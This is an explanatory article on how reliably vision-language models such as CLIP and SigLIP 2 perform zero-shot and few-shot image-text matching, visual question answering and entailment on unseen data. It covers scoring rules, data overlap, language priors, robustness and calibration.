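# Zero-shot and few-shot vision-language models on image-text matching, visual question answering and entailment: how reliable they are on unseen data

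## The three tasks and what "unseen" means

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and returns either a score for how well they match or newly generated text. Developers train these models on very large collections of images with accompanying text, mostly from the web, then use them for tasks they were not explicitly trained to do. CLIP (2021), Flamingo (2022), BLIP-2 (2023) and GPT-4V (2023) made the approach well known, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now routinely accept images.

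Researchers often test these models on image-text matching, visual question answering (VQA) and visual entailment. A high score on unseen data would be good evidence that a model will work well on a user's own photographs. But it is hard to establish that the data was unseen, partly because "unseen" can mean several things.

### One photograph, three tasks

Take a holiday snapshot: a woman in a yellow raincoat throws a stick for a brown dog on a wet beach.

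In image-text matching, the model matches captions to images, or predicts whether a given caption and image belong together. Given the snapshot and a set of captions, it should rank "A woman throws a stick for a dog by the sea" above "Two men repair a bicycle". The task also runs the other way, with the model picking the right image for a caption. The model only has to produce a number for each pair, without writing any text.

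In visual question answering (VQA), the model answers a question about an image, such as "What is the woman throwing?", in words. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the free-form version of the task in *VQA*, and gave helping visually impaired people as one of its uses.

In visual entailment, the model judges whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it undecided. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Entailment Task for Visually-Grounded Language Learning*, adapted the task from an older one that used a sentence in place of the image. The snapshot supports "A person is outdoors with an animal" and contradicts "The woman is sitting in a kitchen". It leaves "The dog belongs to the woman" undecided, since she may be minding it for a neighbour. Researchers call this third verdict "neutral", and it is the main difference from a yes/no question.

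### How researchers score them

For retrieval, the form of matching that ranks a whole pile, the usual score is recall at K. *HADA* (2023), a paper on image-text retrieval, gives the formula, which in words is:

R@K = (queries with a correct match among the top K results) / (all queries)

R@1, the strictest version, is the share of searches in which the top-ranked result is right. One common test set comes from Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs from the website Flickr. It has 1,000 images and 5,000 captions, according to *ELIP* (2025), a paper on image search. A model given an image can rank any of that image's five captions first to be right, while a model given a caption has only one right image to find, so papers report the two directions separately. Random ranking scores about 0.1% in either direction. *Explain Images with Multimodal Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mao, Xu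 and colleagues, 2014) compared its system with random ranking and reported 18.4% from image to text and 12.6% from text to image. An R@1 figure means little without the number of candidates, because finding one picture among 100 is much easier than finding it among 1,000.

VQA needs a rule for questions on which people disagree. Agrawal and colleagues collected ten answers to each question from ten different people and gave credit like this:

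accuracy = min(n / 3, 1)

where n is the number of people who gave exactly that answer. Suppose eight people answer "stick" and two answer "branch". A model that answers "stick" gets full marks. One that answers "branch" gets 2/3, or about 0.67, by the plain formula. The official figure is a little lower. To keep machine scores consistent with human ones, the scorers leave out each of the ten people in turn and average the ten results. Leaving out a "stick" person keeps both votes for "branch" and gives 2/3, which happens eight times. Leaving out a "branch" person keeps one vote and gives 1/3, which happens twice. The average is (8 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.60.

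The rule can be too lenient or too strict. Kafle and Kanan (2016), in *Visual Question Answering*, pointed out that opposite answers can both earn full marks, for example when four people say "left" and six say "right". They also calculated that a system answering "yes" to every yes/no question would score 71% on those questions, when the score should ideally be about 50%. But the rule compares exact strings after light tidying, so "a piece of driftwood" scores zero if none of the ten people used those words, even if it describes the object well.

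Entailment has the simplest score, three-way accuracy, which is the share of image-sentence pairs for which the model picks the correct verdict out of three. If the three verdicts are equally common, random guessing is right a third of the time.

Papers often compare these scores with a human score, which was 83.30% on the original VQA data. Such human scores are less reliable than they look. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, reviewed 101 reports that introduced VQA benchmarks and found that 52 gave no human score. They then tested 153 people on 960 items. People who saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards got 66.9% right, while people who read the question first and viewed the image without a time limit got 81.0%. Of 20 models, 13 scored higher than the first group, but only 6 scored higher than the second. Whether a model is "better than humans"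 can therefore depend on the viewing condition, which hardly any benchmark report states.

### Zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuning

The terms for how much task-specific data a model gets come largely from work on text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the paper that introduced the language model GPT-3, places them on a scale. Fine-tuning means training the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, further on labelled examples from the target task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands. In the few-shot setting, the model gets a small number of solved examples in its prompt, called in-context examples, and its weights don't change. The paper's experiments usually used 10 to 100 such examples. In the zero-shot setting, the model gets only an instruction.

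Brown and colleagues conceded that zero-shot tests are sometimes "unfairly hard", since even a person may need one example to see what format the answer should take. This is a practical problem in VQA, which scores answers by exact match. A model that answers correctly in a full sentence can score lower than one that has learned from examples to give a one-word answer such as "stick".

Vision researchers use both terms more loosely. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. For their few-shot tests, they fitted a small classifier to CLIP's internal representations of a few labelled images per category, instead of putting examples in a prompt.

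Radford and colleagues also used "zero-shot" to mean unseen datasets, whereas earlier vision research used it to mean unseen object categories. In *Zero-Shot Learning*, Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) state the condition as having no classes in common between training and test. A system might learn from labelled photographs of horses and tigers, together with lists of attributes, and then have to recognise a zebra from the attributes "hoofed" and "striped" alone. CLIP's training data may have included many captioned images of zebras from the web, but its result on an animal dataset still counts as zero-shot under Radford and colleagues' definition if it wasn't trained on that dataset's labelled examples.

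That is a reasonable thing to measure, and probably closer to what users care about, but it does not guarantee that the model has never seen a zebra. It also does not rule out all use of labelled data. Radford and colleagues acknowledged that while developing CLIP they had repeatedly checked its performance on full validation sets, which often had thousands of labelled examples. Those labels guided their choices, although CLIP was not trained on them.

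### Five things that can be unseen

A claim that a model works on "unseen data" can refer to at least five different things.

| What is unseen | Example with the beach snapshot | What may still be familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Task format | A model whose only training was matching captions to images has to answer "What is the woman throwing?" | Dogs, beaches, even this photograph |
| Dataset | The snapshot belongs to a test collection whose labelled examples played no part in training | Other copies of the snapshot on the web |
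| Individual image | Nobody had put the snapshot online when training ended | Thousands of other dogs on other beaches |
| Concept | The dog belongs to a breed that appears in no training picture or caption | Everything else in the scene |
| Event after training | The snapshot shows the beach on the day after an oil spill that happened last week | What beaches and oil spills look like |

Concepts that a dataset treats as unseen may have appeared in a model's training data. Xian and colleagues found this problem in a popular animal dataset. It reserved ten classes for testing, but six of them also appeared in ImageNet, the large labelled collection used to train the networks that processed the images. Accuracy was higher on those six.

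The same image can also end up in both the training and test data, with different sentences attached. Xie and colleagues noticed that this could happen with the existing split of the older sentence dataset from which they built their entailment dataset, so they split the data again by image.

The date of an image gives a firmer guarantee that a model has not seen it, but the objects it shows may still be familiar. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on two datasets, ObjectNet and Hateful Memes, that contained images newer than its training data, so CLIP cannot have memorised those images. But ObjectNet's object categories were familiar, because they were designed to overlap closely with ImageNet's. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was the reverse case. CLIP could read printed text well, but its training data contained almost nothing that looked like those digits, and a very simple classifier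 working on raw pixels beat it.

None of these cases tests the last row of the table. A model can recognise every object in a photograph taken this morning and still fail to identify what happened there. Success in one row is weak evidence about the others, and a paper that reports only "zero-shot accuracy" usually covers only the second of the five rows.

### Two ways a score can overstate ability

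Data overlap is the presence of test images, or near copies of them, in the training data. It is hard to avoid or measure when models are trained on web-scale data. Brown and colleagues tried to remove test material from GPT-3's training text, but a bug in their filter left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Radford and colleagues instead searched for copies after training. They found a median overlap of 2.2% across 35 datasets, with little effect on accuracy, but could not check how many copies their detector had missed among 400 million image-text pairs.

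How much an overlap between training and test images matters depends on the text paired with the image in training. The largest overlap Radford and colleagues found, 21.5%, was in a test of naming the country where a photograph was taken, and it raised CLIP's accuracy by only 0.2 points. The text paired with the copies often did not mention the place, so CLIP had often seen the picture without the answer. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), a paper on curating training data, applies this distinction by removing a training example only if both its image and its text match a test item. Researchers often reuse one image with new questions, and a question such as "What is the title of this chart?" goes with thousands of unrelated charts. *MMBench-Live* (2026), which describes a regularly updated benchmark, is stricter and warns that leakage of either the text or the images can inflate scores.

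For VQA the stricter view looks safer. The VQA images come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with five captions each, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) lists COCO among the datasets that researchers have used for both training and testing. A caption can contain the answer to a question about its image. Agrawal and colleagues found that people who could not see the picture scored 40.81% when given only the question and 57.47% when also given a caption. A model that had memorised the captions of its test images could gain some of the same advantage.

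The 40.81% points to the other problem, language priors, which can arise without a leak. A language prior is a tendency to answer from the wording of the question and general knowledge instead of the image. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) found that such guesses were often right in the first VQA dataset. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. This was partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the image, so they asked about a clock tower when they could see one.

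A question's wording can hint at its answer, so balancing the answers across the whole dataset would not have helped. The answer was "yes" for 98% of questions beginning "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those beginning "Is the man standing". Goyal and colleagues therefore built the second version of the dataset, VQAv2, from pairs of images. For each question, they showed workers 24 pictures similar to the original and asked for one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten new people then answered the question for the chosen picture. The beach snapshot might be paired with a picture of a similar beach where a woman throws a ball. A model that ignores the pictures must give the same answer for both, so it gets at least one wrong.

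The pairing reduced the prior without removing it. The accuracy of a model given only the questions fell from 48.21% on the old data to 41.40% on the new, still far above the 24.04% that comes from always giving the most common answer. Workers could not find a partner picture for 22% of the questions (pictures of bananas that aren't yellow, for example, are hard to find). The pairs also show whether a model's answer changes with the picture, which average accuracy does not. One strong system of the time, trained on the old data, gave the same answer to both pictures in 59.9% of pairs. Training it on the new data lowered that to 49.4%, but it still answered correctly for both pictures in only 17.7% of pairs.

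Ten years on, the size of the problem varies a great deal from test to test. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six widely used benchmarks without the images. The models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. That ratio includes lucky guesses, so it overstates how much the wording gives away, but it is still remarkable. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result: six smaller open models dropped to between 1% and 9% without the image. The two studies used different models and different questions, so we can't tell from the comparison alone which made the difference. A VQA score is much easier to interpret alongside the same model's score without the images.

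Misinformation is difficult for all three tasks. Xie and colleagues named fake-news detection as a use for visual entailment, since a model could compare a claim with its picture and report any contradiction. This doesn't help when a false caption contradicts nothing in the picture. Suppose someone posts the beach snapshot, which is years old, with the words "Dog walkers return to the beach after Tuesday's oil spill". Every visible detail agrees with the caption, so a matching model may well score the pair highly. The correct entailment verdict is "undecided", which doesn't tell a reader whether the post is true. If the spill happened after the model's training, nothing it learned can settle the question, and a language prior will favour whatever sounds plausible. Benchmark averages also describe pictures and sentences that nobody chose in order to fool a model or a reader, whereas someone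 spreading misinformation can keep trying captions until one goes undetected.

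## CLIP: matching pictures to text by similarity

OpenAI published CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in 2021. Of the three tasks, the model does only image-text matching. It takes an image and a text and returns one number for how well they match. It cannot write text, but people can use it to classify images, and even to answer questions, by recasting the task as a choice among captions. This worked very well for naming objects but badly for counting them.

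### Training on 400 million pairs

CLIP consists of two neural networks called encoders. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a text of up to 76 tokens (words or pieces of words). CLIP then converts both lists to the same number of entries and rescales each so that the squares of its entries add up to 1. Each resulting list is called an embedding and can be pictured as an arrow of length 1. CLIP measures how well an image and a text match by the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It computes this cosine by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

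During training, CLIP processes N image-text pairs at a time and computes the cosine of every image with every text. This gives an N by N table, with the N real pairs on the diagonal and N² − N wrong pairs everywhere else. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each table had more than a billion entries. Training pushes the cosines on the diagonal up and the others down. Let s(i, j) be the cosine of image i and text j, multiplied by a scale factor. Each pair i then contributes two terms to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

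image to text: −ln( exp(s(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)) )

text to image: −ln( exp(s(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(s(j, i)) )

The first fraction is the probability CLIP gives the right text for image i, out of all the texts in the batch. The second is the probability it gives the right image for text i. A term is 0 if CLIP gives the right partner a probability of 1, and about 10.4 (ln 32,768) if it spreads its probability evenly over the batch. The full loss is called "symmetric cross-entropy" because it averages the two terms over all pairs. CLIP also learns the scale factor, which started at about 14. The researchers capped it at 100 to keep training stable.

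Before trying matching, CLIP's developers trained a model to predict each caption word for word, which is hard because people write many different things next to a picture. That model learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted only which words the caption contained. Switching from predicting words to matching whole texts with pictures made learning another four times as efficient.

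To collect the 400 million pairs, the team searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. The team kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The model processed 12.8 billion images, counting repeats.

The training loss treats the text that came with an image as the correct match, whether or not it describes the image accurately. Most of the wrong texts in a random batch are about unrelated things, so a few key words are often enough to rule them out, and training does little to teach CLIP who is doing what to whom.

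### Turning captions into a classifier

To sort photographs into dogs, cats and horses, a user writes one sentence per category, such as "A photo of a dog." The text encoder turns each sentence into an embedding, and CLIP picks the category whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's embedding. This is a linear classifier whose weights come from sentences instead of labelled images. The user computes these weights once and reuses them for every photograph.

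CLIP's accuracy depends on how the category names are worded. ImageNet's 1,000 categories include both construction cranes and the birds called cranes, and the name "crane" alone doesn't distinguish them. In a dataset of pets, "boxer" means a dog, but the text encoder receives only the word, without that context. Single-word captions are also rare on the web. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points on ImageNet just by putting each name into "A photo of a {label}." They added "a type of pet" for pets and specified that satellite pictures came from a satellite.

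CLIP's developers then wrote 80 templates for ImageNet, including "A photo of a big {label}" and "A photo of a small {label}", and averaged the 80 text embeddings for each category. This technique, called ensembling, added another 3.5 points, bringing the total gain from prompts and ensembling to almost 5. The average gain across 36 datasets was also almost 5 points, about as much as from using four times the computing power. A zero-shot score therefore depends on the prompts as well as the model.

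### What the probability compares

CLIP turns cosines into probabilities with the softmax function, the same fraction that appears in its loss:

probability of caption k = exp(100 × cosₖ) / Σⱼ exp(100 × cosⱼ)

Suppose a user offers three captions for the beach snapshot, with these cosines:

| Caption | Cosine | Times 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman throws a stick for a dog on a beach | 0.28 | 28 | 0.95 |
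| A man walks a dog on a beach | 0.25 | 25 | 0.05 |
| Two men repair a bicycle | 0.20 | 20 | 0.0003 |

Only the differences between the cosines affect the last column. If the first caption has a weight of 1, the second has a weight of exp(−3), or about 0.05, and the third exp(−8), or about 0.0003. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.0501, gives the last column. A gap of 0.03 between two cosines produces a ratio of about 20 to 1 between their weights.

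The probabilities compare the captions with each other and do not show whether any of them is true. Subtracting 0.1 from all three cosines would leave the probabilities unchanged, even though every caption would then match the picture less well. Deleting the first caption would raise the second caption's probability from 5% to 99.3%, even though the second caption is false. If the user provides only one caption, the formula returns 100% whatever the caption is.

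Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on 515 images from surveillance cameras. Given at least six descriptions of the scene, CLIP chose the right one 91.8% of the time. When they added a close but wrong description, such as "parking lot with red car" for a lot with a white car, accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the added description 40.7% of the time.

The choice of labels had worse effects in a test on photographs of faces. The researchers gave CLIP labels for race and gender, as well as labels for criminals and animals. CLIP put 35.0% of children aged three to nine into the criminal or animal categories. Adding the label "child" reduced this to 4.3% with the same model and photographs.

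### Results on standard test sets

In zero-shot tests on Flickr30K, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 88.0% of images and the correct image first for 68.7% of captions. UNITER, an earlier model, had scored 83.6% and 68.7% zero-shot, so CLIP improved only at finding captions for images. The best fine-tuned systems of the time reached 88.7% and 76.7%. CLIP did much worse on COCO, with 58.4% and 37.8%, partly because that test has 5,000 images to search instead of 1,000.

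The ImageNet result drew more attention. CLIP classified 76.2% of images correctly without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training examples, matching ResNet-101, a standard network trained on them. The previous zero-shot attempt that Radford and colleagues cite scored 11.5%.

On 16 of 27 datasets, zero-shot CLIP beat a classifier trained on the dataset's labelled examples using features from an older network, ResNet-50. It was 28.9 points ahead at identifying car models but 37.1 points behind at classifying land use from satellite images. A classifier trained on CLIP's own features is a better comparison. Zero-shot CLIP scored 10 to 25 points lower than that classifier on most datasets, so the image encoder had captured a good deal of information that matching images to captions did not use.

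A few labelled examples did not help in the way one might expect. Zero-shot CLIP did about as well as a classifier fitted to its features with four examples per category, and one example per category gave worse results than none. People are different. Five volunteers who sorted photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds got 54% right with no examples and 76% with one picture of each breed. Almost all of the gain came on pictures they had been unsure about. (CLIP got 93.5% on the same photographs, so the volunteers were learning faster from a much lower start.)

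These scores probably overstate somewhat how well CLIP performs on new tasks. The researchers used repeated checks on full validation sets to guide CLIP's design, which a user with a new task and no labelled examples cannot do. They also conceded that their collection of 27 datasets was "somewhat haphazardly assembled" and had evolved together with CLIP.

### Accuracy when the pictures change

ImageNet accuracy had long been a poor guide to accuracy on other photographs. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on seven datasets of new pictures showing the same kinds of objects as ImageNet. ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on these datasets as on ImageNet.

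A better model usually does better everywhere, so a high score on shifted data may only reflect a high score on the original test. Taori and colleagues had proposed a measure in 2020 that takes this into account:

effective robustness = accuracy under distribution shift − accuracy predicted from the ImageNet score

The prediction comes from a line fitted to many models trained on ImageNet. The models fall close to this line when each accuracy p is converted to ln(p / (1 − p)). Because CLIP and ResNet-101 have the same ImageNet score, the gap between their columns in the table below approximates CLIP's effective robustness. The table covers five of the seven datasets, and all figures are percentages.

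| Test set | How it differs from ImageNet | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, fitted to ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | – | 76.2 | 76.2 | 85.4 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, nearly the same collection method | 64.3 | 70.1 | 75.9 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys and other renditions | 37.7 | 88.9 | 84.2 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual positions and places | 32.6 | 72.3 | 66.2 |
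| ImageNet Sketch | Sketches | 25.2 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that an ImageNet model got wrong | 2.7 | 77.1 | 75.3 |

The ImageNet-A row is the most striking, but it is also the least fair comparison. The dataset's makers kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, so a very similar network was bound to do badly. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a much stronger model trained with ImageNet's labels, scored 84.9% and beat CLIP. On sketches, that model scored only 47.6%, despite scoring 88.3% on ImageNet, so CLIP's advantage there is harder to attribute to the choice of comparison model.

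Some of CLIP's advantage across all seven datasets came from its flexible labels. YouTube-BB, one of the two datasets missing from the table, has a category "person", which ImageNet lacks. An ImageNet model can only identify people through narrower categories such as baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver, while CLIP can use the word "person" as a label. Writing labels to suit each dataset raised CLIP's accuracy on YouTube-BB by 26.9 points, but made no difference on four of the seven datasets.

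For the last column of the table, the researchers kept the image encoder fixed and fitted a classifier to its output using ImageNet's training examples. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, which they equate with about three years of progress in the field, but average accuracy on the seven shifted datasets fell slightly. Accuracy improved much on only one of the seven, ImageNetV2, which is the most like the original. What the classifier learned from the 1.28 million labels was largely specific to ImageNet, and the researchers did not claim to know why. The experiment also does not show that avoiding those labels made CLIP robust, since CLIP differed from the other models in its training data too.

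*A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2023) compared how 83 CLIP models and 127 ImageNet models handled changes in ten visual factors. Relative to their overall accuracy, the CLIP models handled six of them better, including size, colour and texture. They did worse when an object was in an unusual pose or only partly visible, both of which are common in people's own snapshots.

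### Digits, counting and questions

CLIP's best-known failure is on MNIST's handwritten digits, which resemble almost nothing in its training data. CLIP identified 88.4% of them correctly, while logistic regression, a simple classifier, got 92.5% from the raw pixels. Radford and colleagues concluded that CLIP does little to solve the problem of poor generalisation. It avoids the problem by training on so much data that nearly everything should be familiar, and MNIST shows how easily that assumption fails.

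The image encoder was not blind to the digits. A classifier trained on its output got 99.2% right, which suggests that the weak point was the link between the images and phrases such as "a photo of the number 7". Several other tasks showed a similar gap:

| Task | Options | Random guessing | CLIP, zero-shot | Classifier trained on CLIP's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 10% | 88.4% | 99.2% |
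| Land use from satellite images (EuroSAT) | 10 | 10% | 59.6% | 98.1% |
| Number of objects in a simple scene (CLEVR) | 8 | 12.5% | 24.8% | 60.3% |
| Distance to the nearest car (KITTI) | 4 | 25% | 21.9% | 69.2% |

Counting stayed hard even with labelled examples. Without such examples, CLIP did no better than chance on the distance task, apparently because the task was so unlike anything in web captions. It was also near chance at detecting small details in surveillance images, such as a person standing in the corner. Checking a caption against a photograph often requires detecting such details.

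The researchers doubted that zero-shot tests are always meaningful. One of their datasets involves detecting tumours in microscope images of lymph nodes, which most people could not do without training either. That is a fair excuse for poor results on tumours, but not on counting objects, which most people can do without special training.

CLIP was even less suited to answering questions about images. The most direct method is to join the question to each candidate answer and let CLIP choose the text that best matches the image. Shen and colleagues tried this in 2021, with text of the form "question: … answer: …". In *UniFine*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) report that the better of two CLIP models scored 23.07% overall on VQAv2 with this method, with 56.16% on yes/no questions, 9.76% on questions about numbers and 1.39% on everything else. That is slightly below the 24.04% that Goyal and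 colleagues report for always giving the most common answer, which doesn't use the image at all.

CLIP may have recognised what the questions were about and still scored poorly, because its text encoder had learned from captions, and few captions look like a question with an answer attached. An earlier workaround used T5, a language model, to turn each question into a statement with a gap and to shortlist plausible answers before CLIP chose one. That raised the score to between 37% and 39%. Sun and colleagues added close-ups of relevant objects and a caption from a separate captioning model, and reached about 40%.

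It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the image. Language priors influence which answers a language model shortlists, and a model that Goyal and colleagues trained on the questions alone scored 41.40%. Although that model had the advantage of labelled examples, 40% is still weak evidence that CLIP could answer questions about pictures.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE), for which they sort predictions into groups by confidence:

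ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

If a model gives every answer with 95% confidence and gets 80% right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15. Calibration is separate from accuracy, so a model that is wrong half the time can be perfectly calibrated if its confidence is 50% on every answer.

Tu and colleagues found that CLIP's calibration depends on its training data. Models trained on 80 million pairs from LAION, a public collection of web images, were much worse calibrated than standard ImageNet models. Models trained on different parts of LAION could differ in calibration even when their accuracy was similar. Minderer and colleagues (2021) had found CLIP to be well calibrated, but mainly from models trained on OpenAI's own collection. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*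 (2023), by contrast, found CLIP "generally miscalibrated" across prompts and datasets.

The choice of prompt also affects calibration. *C-TPT* (2024) compared 80 templates and found that some with similar accuracy had quite different calibration errors. In tests by Tu and colleagues, a single template gave lower accuracy than the full set of 80 but better calibration. Picking prompts for accuracy alone may therefore give less trustworthy probabilities.

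A simple remedy is temperature scaling, which uses labelled examples to find the softmax scale factor at which confidence best matches accuracy. With a factor of 50 instead of 100, the three beach captions get probabilities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. Their order stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

Tu and colleagues fitted the factor on half of ImageNet's validation images, after which zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy. The improvement carried over to shifted datasets such as ImageNet-A, which was not clearly the case for the other models. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (2024) covered 35 models and found that a correction fitted on one set of labels also worked on another, so someone with no labelled examples of a new task can reuse a correction from an old one.

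In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) extended the comparison to 84 zero-shot and 44 fine-tuned CLIP models, and reported that fine-tuning on ImageNet raised both accuracy and calibration error. Their 2023 text says the error fell, but it also describes the result as a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, which only makes sense if the error rose. The earlier wording is probably a mistake.

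Good calibration on ImageNet depends on every image having a correct label among the 1,000 options. A fact-checker may have only false captions to choose from. The top caption can still get a probability of 95%, and a temperature fitted on ImageNet cannot turn that into a sensible estimate of whether the caption is true.

### The models that took over CLIP's role

Newer models have surpassed CLIP's scores but still use its method. The best-known successor is SigLIP 2, which Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in several sizes (*SigLIP 2*, 2025). On its *SigLIP 2 So400m* model page, Google recommends it for zero-shot classification, for image-text retrieval and as the image encoder inside larger vision-language models, all jobs that CLIP used to do. Xia and Liu still presented it as the frontier model of this type in their September 2026 slides for a Georgia Tech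 course, *CLIP → SigLIP 2*.

SigLIP 2 keeps the two encoders and the table of cosines but changes the loss. Each cell of the table becomes a separate yes-or-no question: do this image and this text belong together? The probability for a pair is

1 / (1 + exp(−(scale × cosine + offset)))

where the model learns both the scale and the offset. Other captions do not enter into it, so all of them can score low for the same image. This removes the oddity of a single caption always getting 100%. A high score still means only that the text resembles the kind that accompanies such an image.

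Training also included writing captions and locating the objects a phrase describes. The data came from a collection of 10 billion images with texts in 109 languages. The largest version reached 85.0% on ImageNet zero-shot, nearly the same as the original CLIP after fitting to ImageNet's labels. It also scored 88.0% on ObjectNet, where the fitted CLIP scored 66.2%. On Flickr30K, it scored 95.4% at finding the text for an image and 86.0% at finding the image for a text. Searching COCO's 5,000 images remained much harder, with the right picture ranked first for 56.1% of captions.

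Some "zero-shot" scores are weaker evidence than others of how a model performs on unseen data. Tschannen and colleagues point out that the training data for DFN, a rival family of models to SigLIP 2, was chosen with a filter fine-tuned on ImageNet, COCO and Flickr. In versions of comparable size, DFN beat SigLIP 2 at finding COCO images, by 59.6% to 54.7%, and was about level with it on ImageNet and Flickr30K. On ObjectNet, which was not among the filter's datasets, DFN trailed by 74.8% to 83.0%. The two families differ in other ways, so the filter may not be the whole explanation, but these results are what one would expect if it had favoured training data similar to the tests.

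High scores on such tests are also an imperfect guide to how well an encoder will work inside a larger model. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) combined 70 image encoders with three small language models and tested the resulting 210 systems on 11 benchmarks, including visual question answering. They then checked whether a simple classifier trained on an encoder's output could predict the ranking. The rank correlation was between 0.48 and 0.59, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

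## What CLIP's training data explain about its accuracy

CLIP scored well on datasets it was not trained on, but its 400 million training pairs may still have covered nearly everything in those datasets. How much this matters depends on whether "seen before" means the same picture, a similar picture, the same kind of object, or the same objects together. Researchers have tested each of these and found different answers.

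### Copies of the test images

To measure data overlap, Radford and colleagues ran a duplicate detector on each test dataset, inspected the closest matches by hand and set a threshold for what to call a copy. They then split the test images into copies and clean images, and calculated

inflation = accuracy on all test images − accuracy on clean images

CLIP's training data contained no detected copies of test images from nine of the 35 datasets, and the average overlap was 3.2%. Accuracy shifted by more than 0.1 percentage points on only seven datasets, and only two of those shifts were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The largest gain was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs with an overlap of 12.1%.

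These figures are small partly because few test images are copies. The inflation in overall accuracy equals the share of copies multiplied by CLIP's advantage on them. On Birdsnap, a 0.6-point inflation with 12.1% copies implies an advantage of about 5 points. At the median overlap of 2.2%, even a 30-point advantage would add only 0.66 points. Copies therefore can't explain much of CLIP's accuracy unless the detector missed most of them.

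The advantage is hard to measure because the copies may be easier or harder than the clean images, and such differences could hide some memorisation. In Kinetics-700, a collection of video clips, many of the "copies" were black frames between scenes, and CLIP scored about 20 points lower on the copies than on the rest. In CIFAR-100, whose images are tiny, the detector wrongly flagged some small birds and planes as copies.

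A bigger limitation is that the detector finds only near-identical pictures. If CLIP had trained on a million photographs of beagles and a test contained a new beagle photograph, the detector would correctly report no overlap.

### Similar pictures

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, extended the search from copies of test images to training images with similar content and style. They used CLIP models trained on LAION because OpenAI's training data is not public, and they measured similarity by the cosine between image embeddings.

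On ImageNet Sketch, CLIP far outscored models trained on ImageNet, but the sketches are much more similar to LAION's images than to ImageNet's. About 3.1% of them had near copies in LAION, against 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no close counterpart in LAION and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. But widely copied sketches may also be clearer than average, so this comparison alone doesn't show that overlap with LAION caused the difference.

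The researchers therefore retrained CLIP without the similar pictures. They started with about 200 million images, including ImageNet's training set, and removed every image that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet training image did. Removing these 8.3 million images lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. Models trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP, would score roughly 14% on the sketches. The similar pictures thus account for about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point lead over such models.

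This result is good evidence that CLIP doesn't just look up the nearest training picture. It doesn't show that CLIP can handle a style it has never seen, because plenty of sketches remained in the training data. The procedure might remove a sketch of a dog that closely resembled a test image, but leave sketches of cats and photographs of dogs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues left open whether CLIP recognises sketched dogs by combining what it learned from each.

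### Varied images, not captions

If similar pictures explain so little of CLIP's lead, something else about its training must explain the rest. CLIP differed from ImageNet models in the number and kind of training images, the loss, and the use of captions and prompts. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of these differences.

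Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so researchers could recover the original title, description and tags for 463,622 of them. They used this dataset, ImageNet-Captions, to train some models the way CLIP is trained and others as ordinary classifiers on the same pictures. Both groups had roughly the same effective robustness, which is how much better a model does on shifted data than its ImageNet accuracy predicts. The CLIP-style models should have had higher effective robustness if learning from language made CLIP robust. Starting them from OpenAI's fully trained text encoder raised their accuracy but not their effective robustness.

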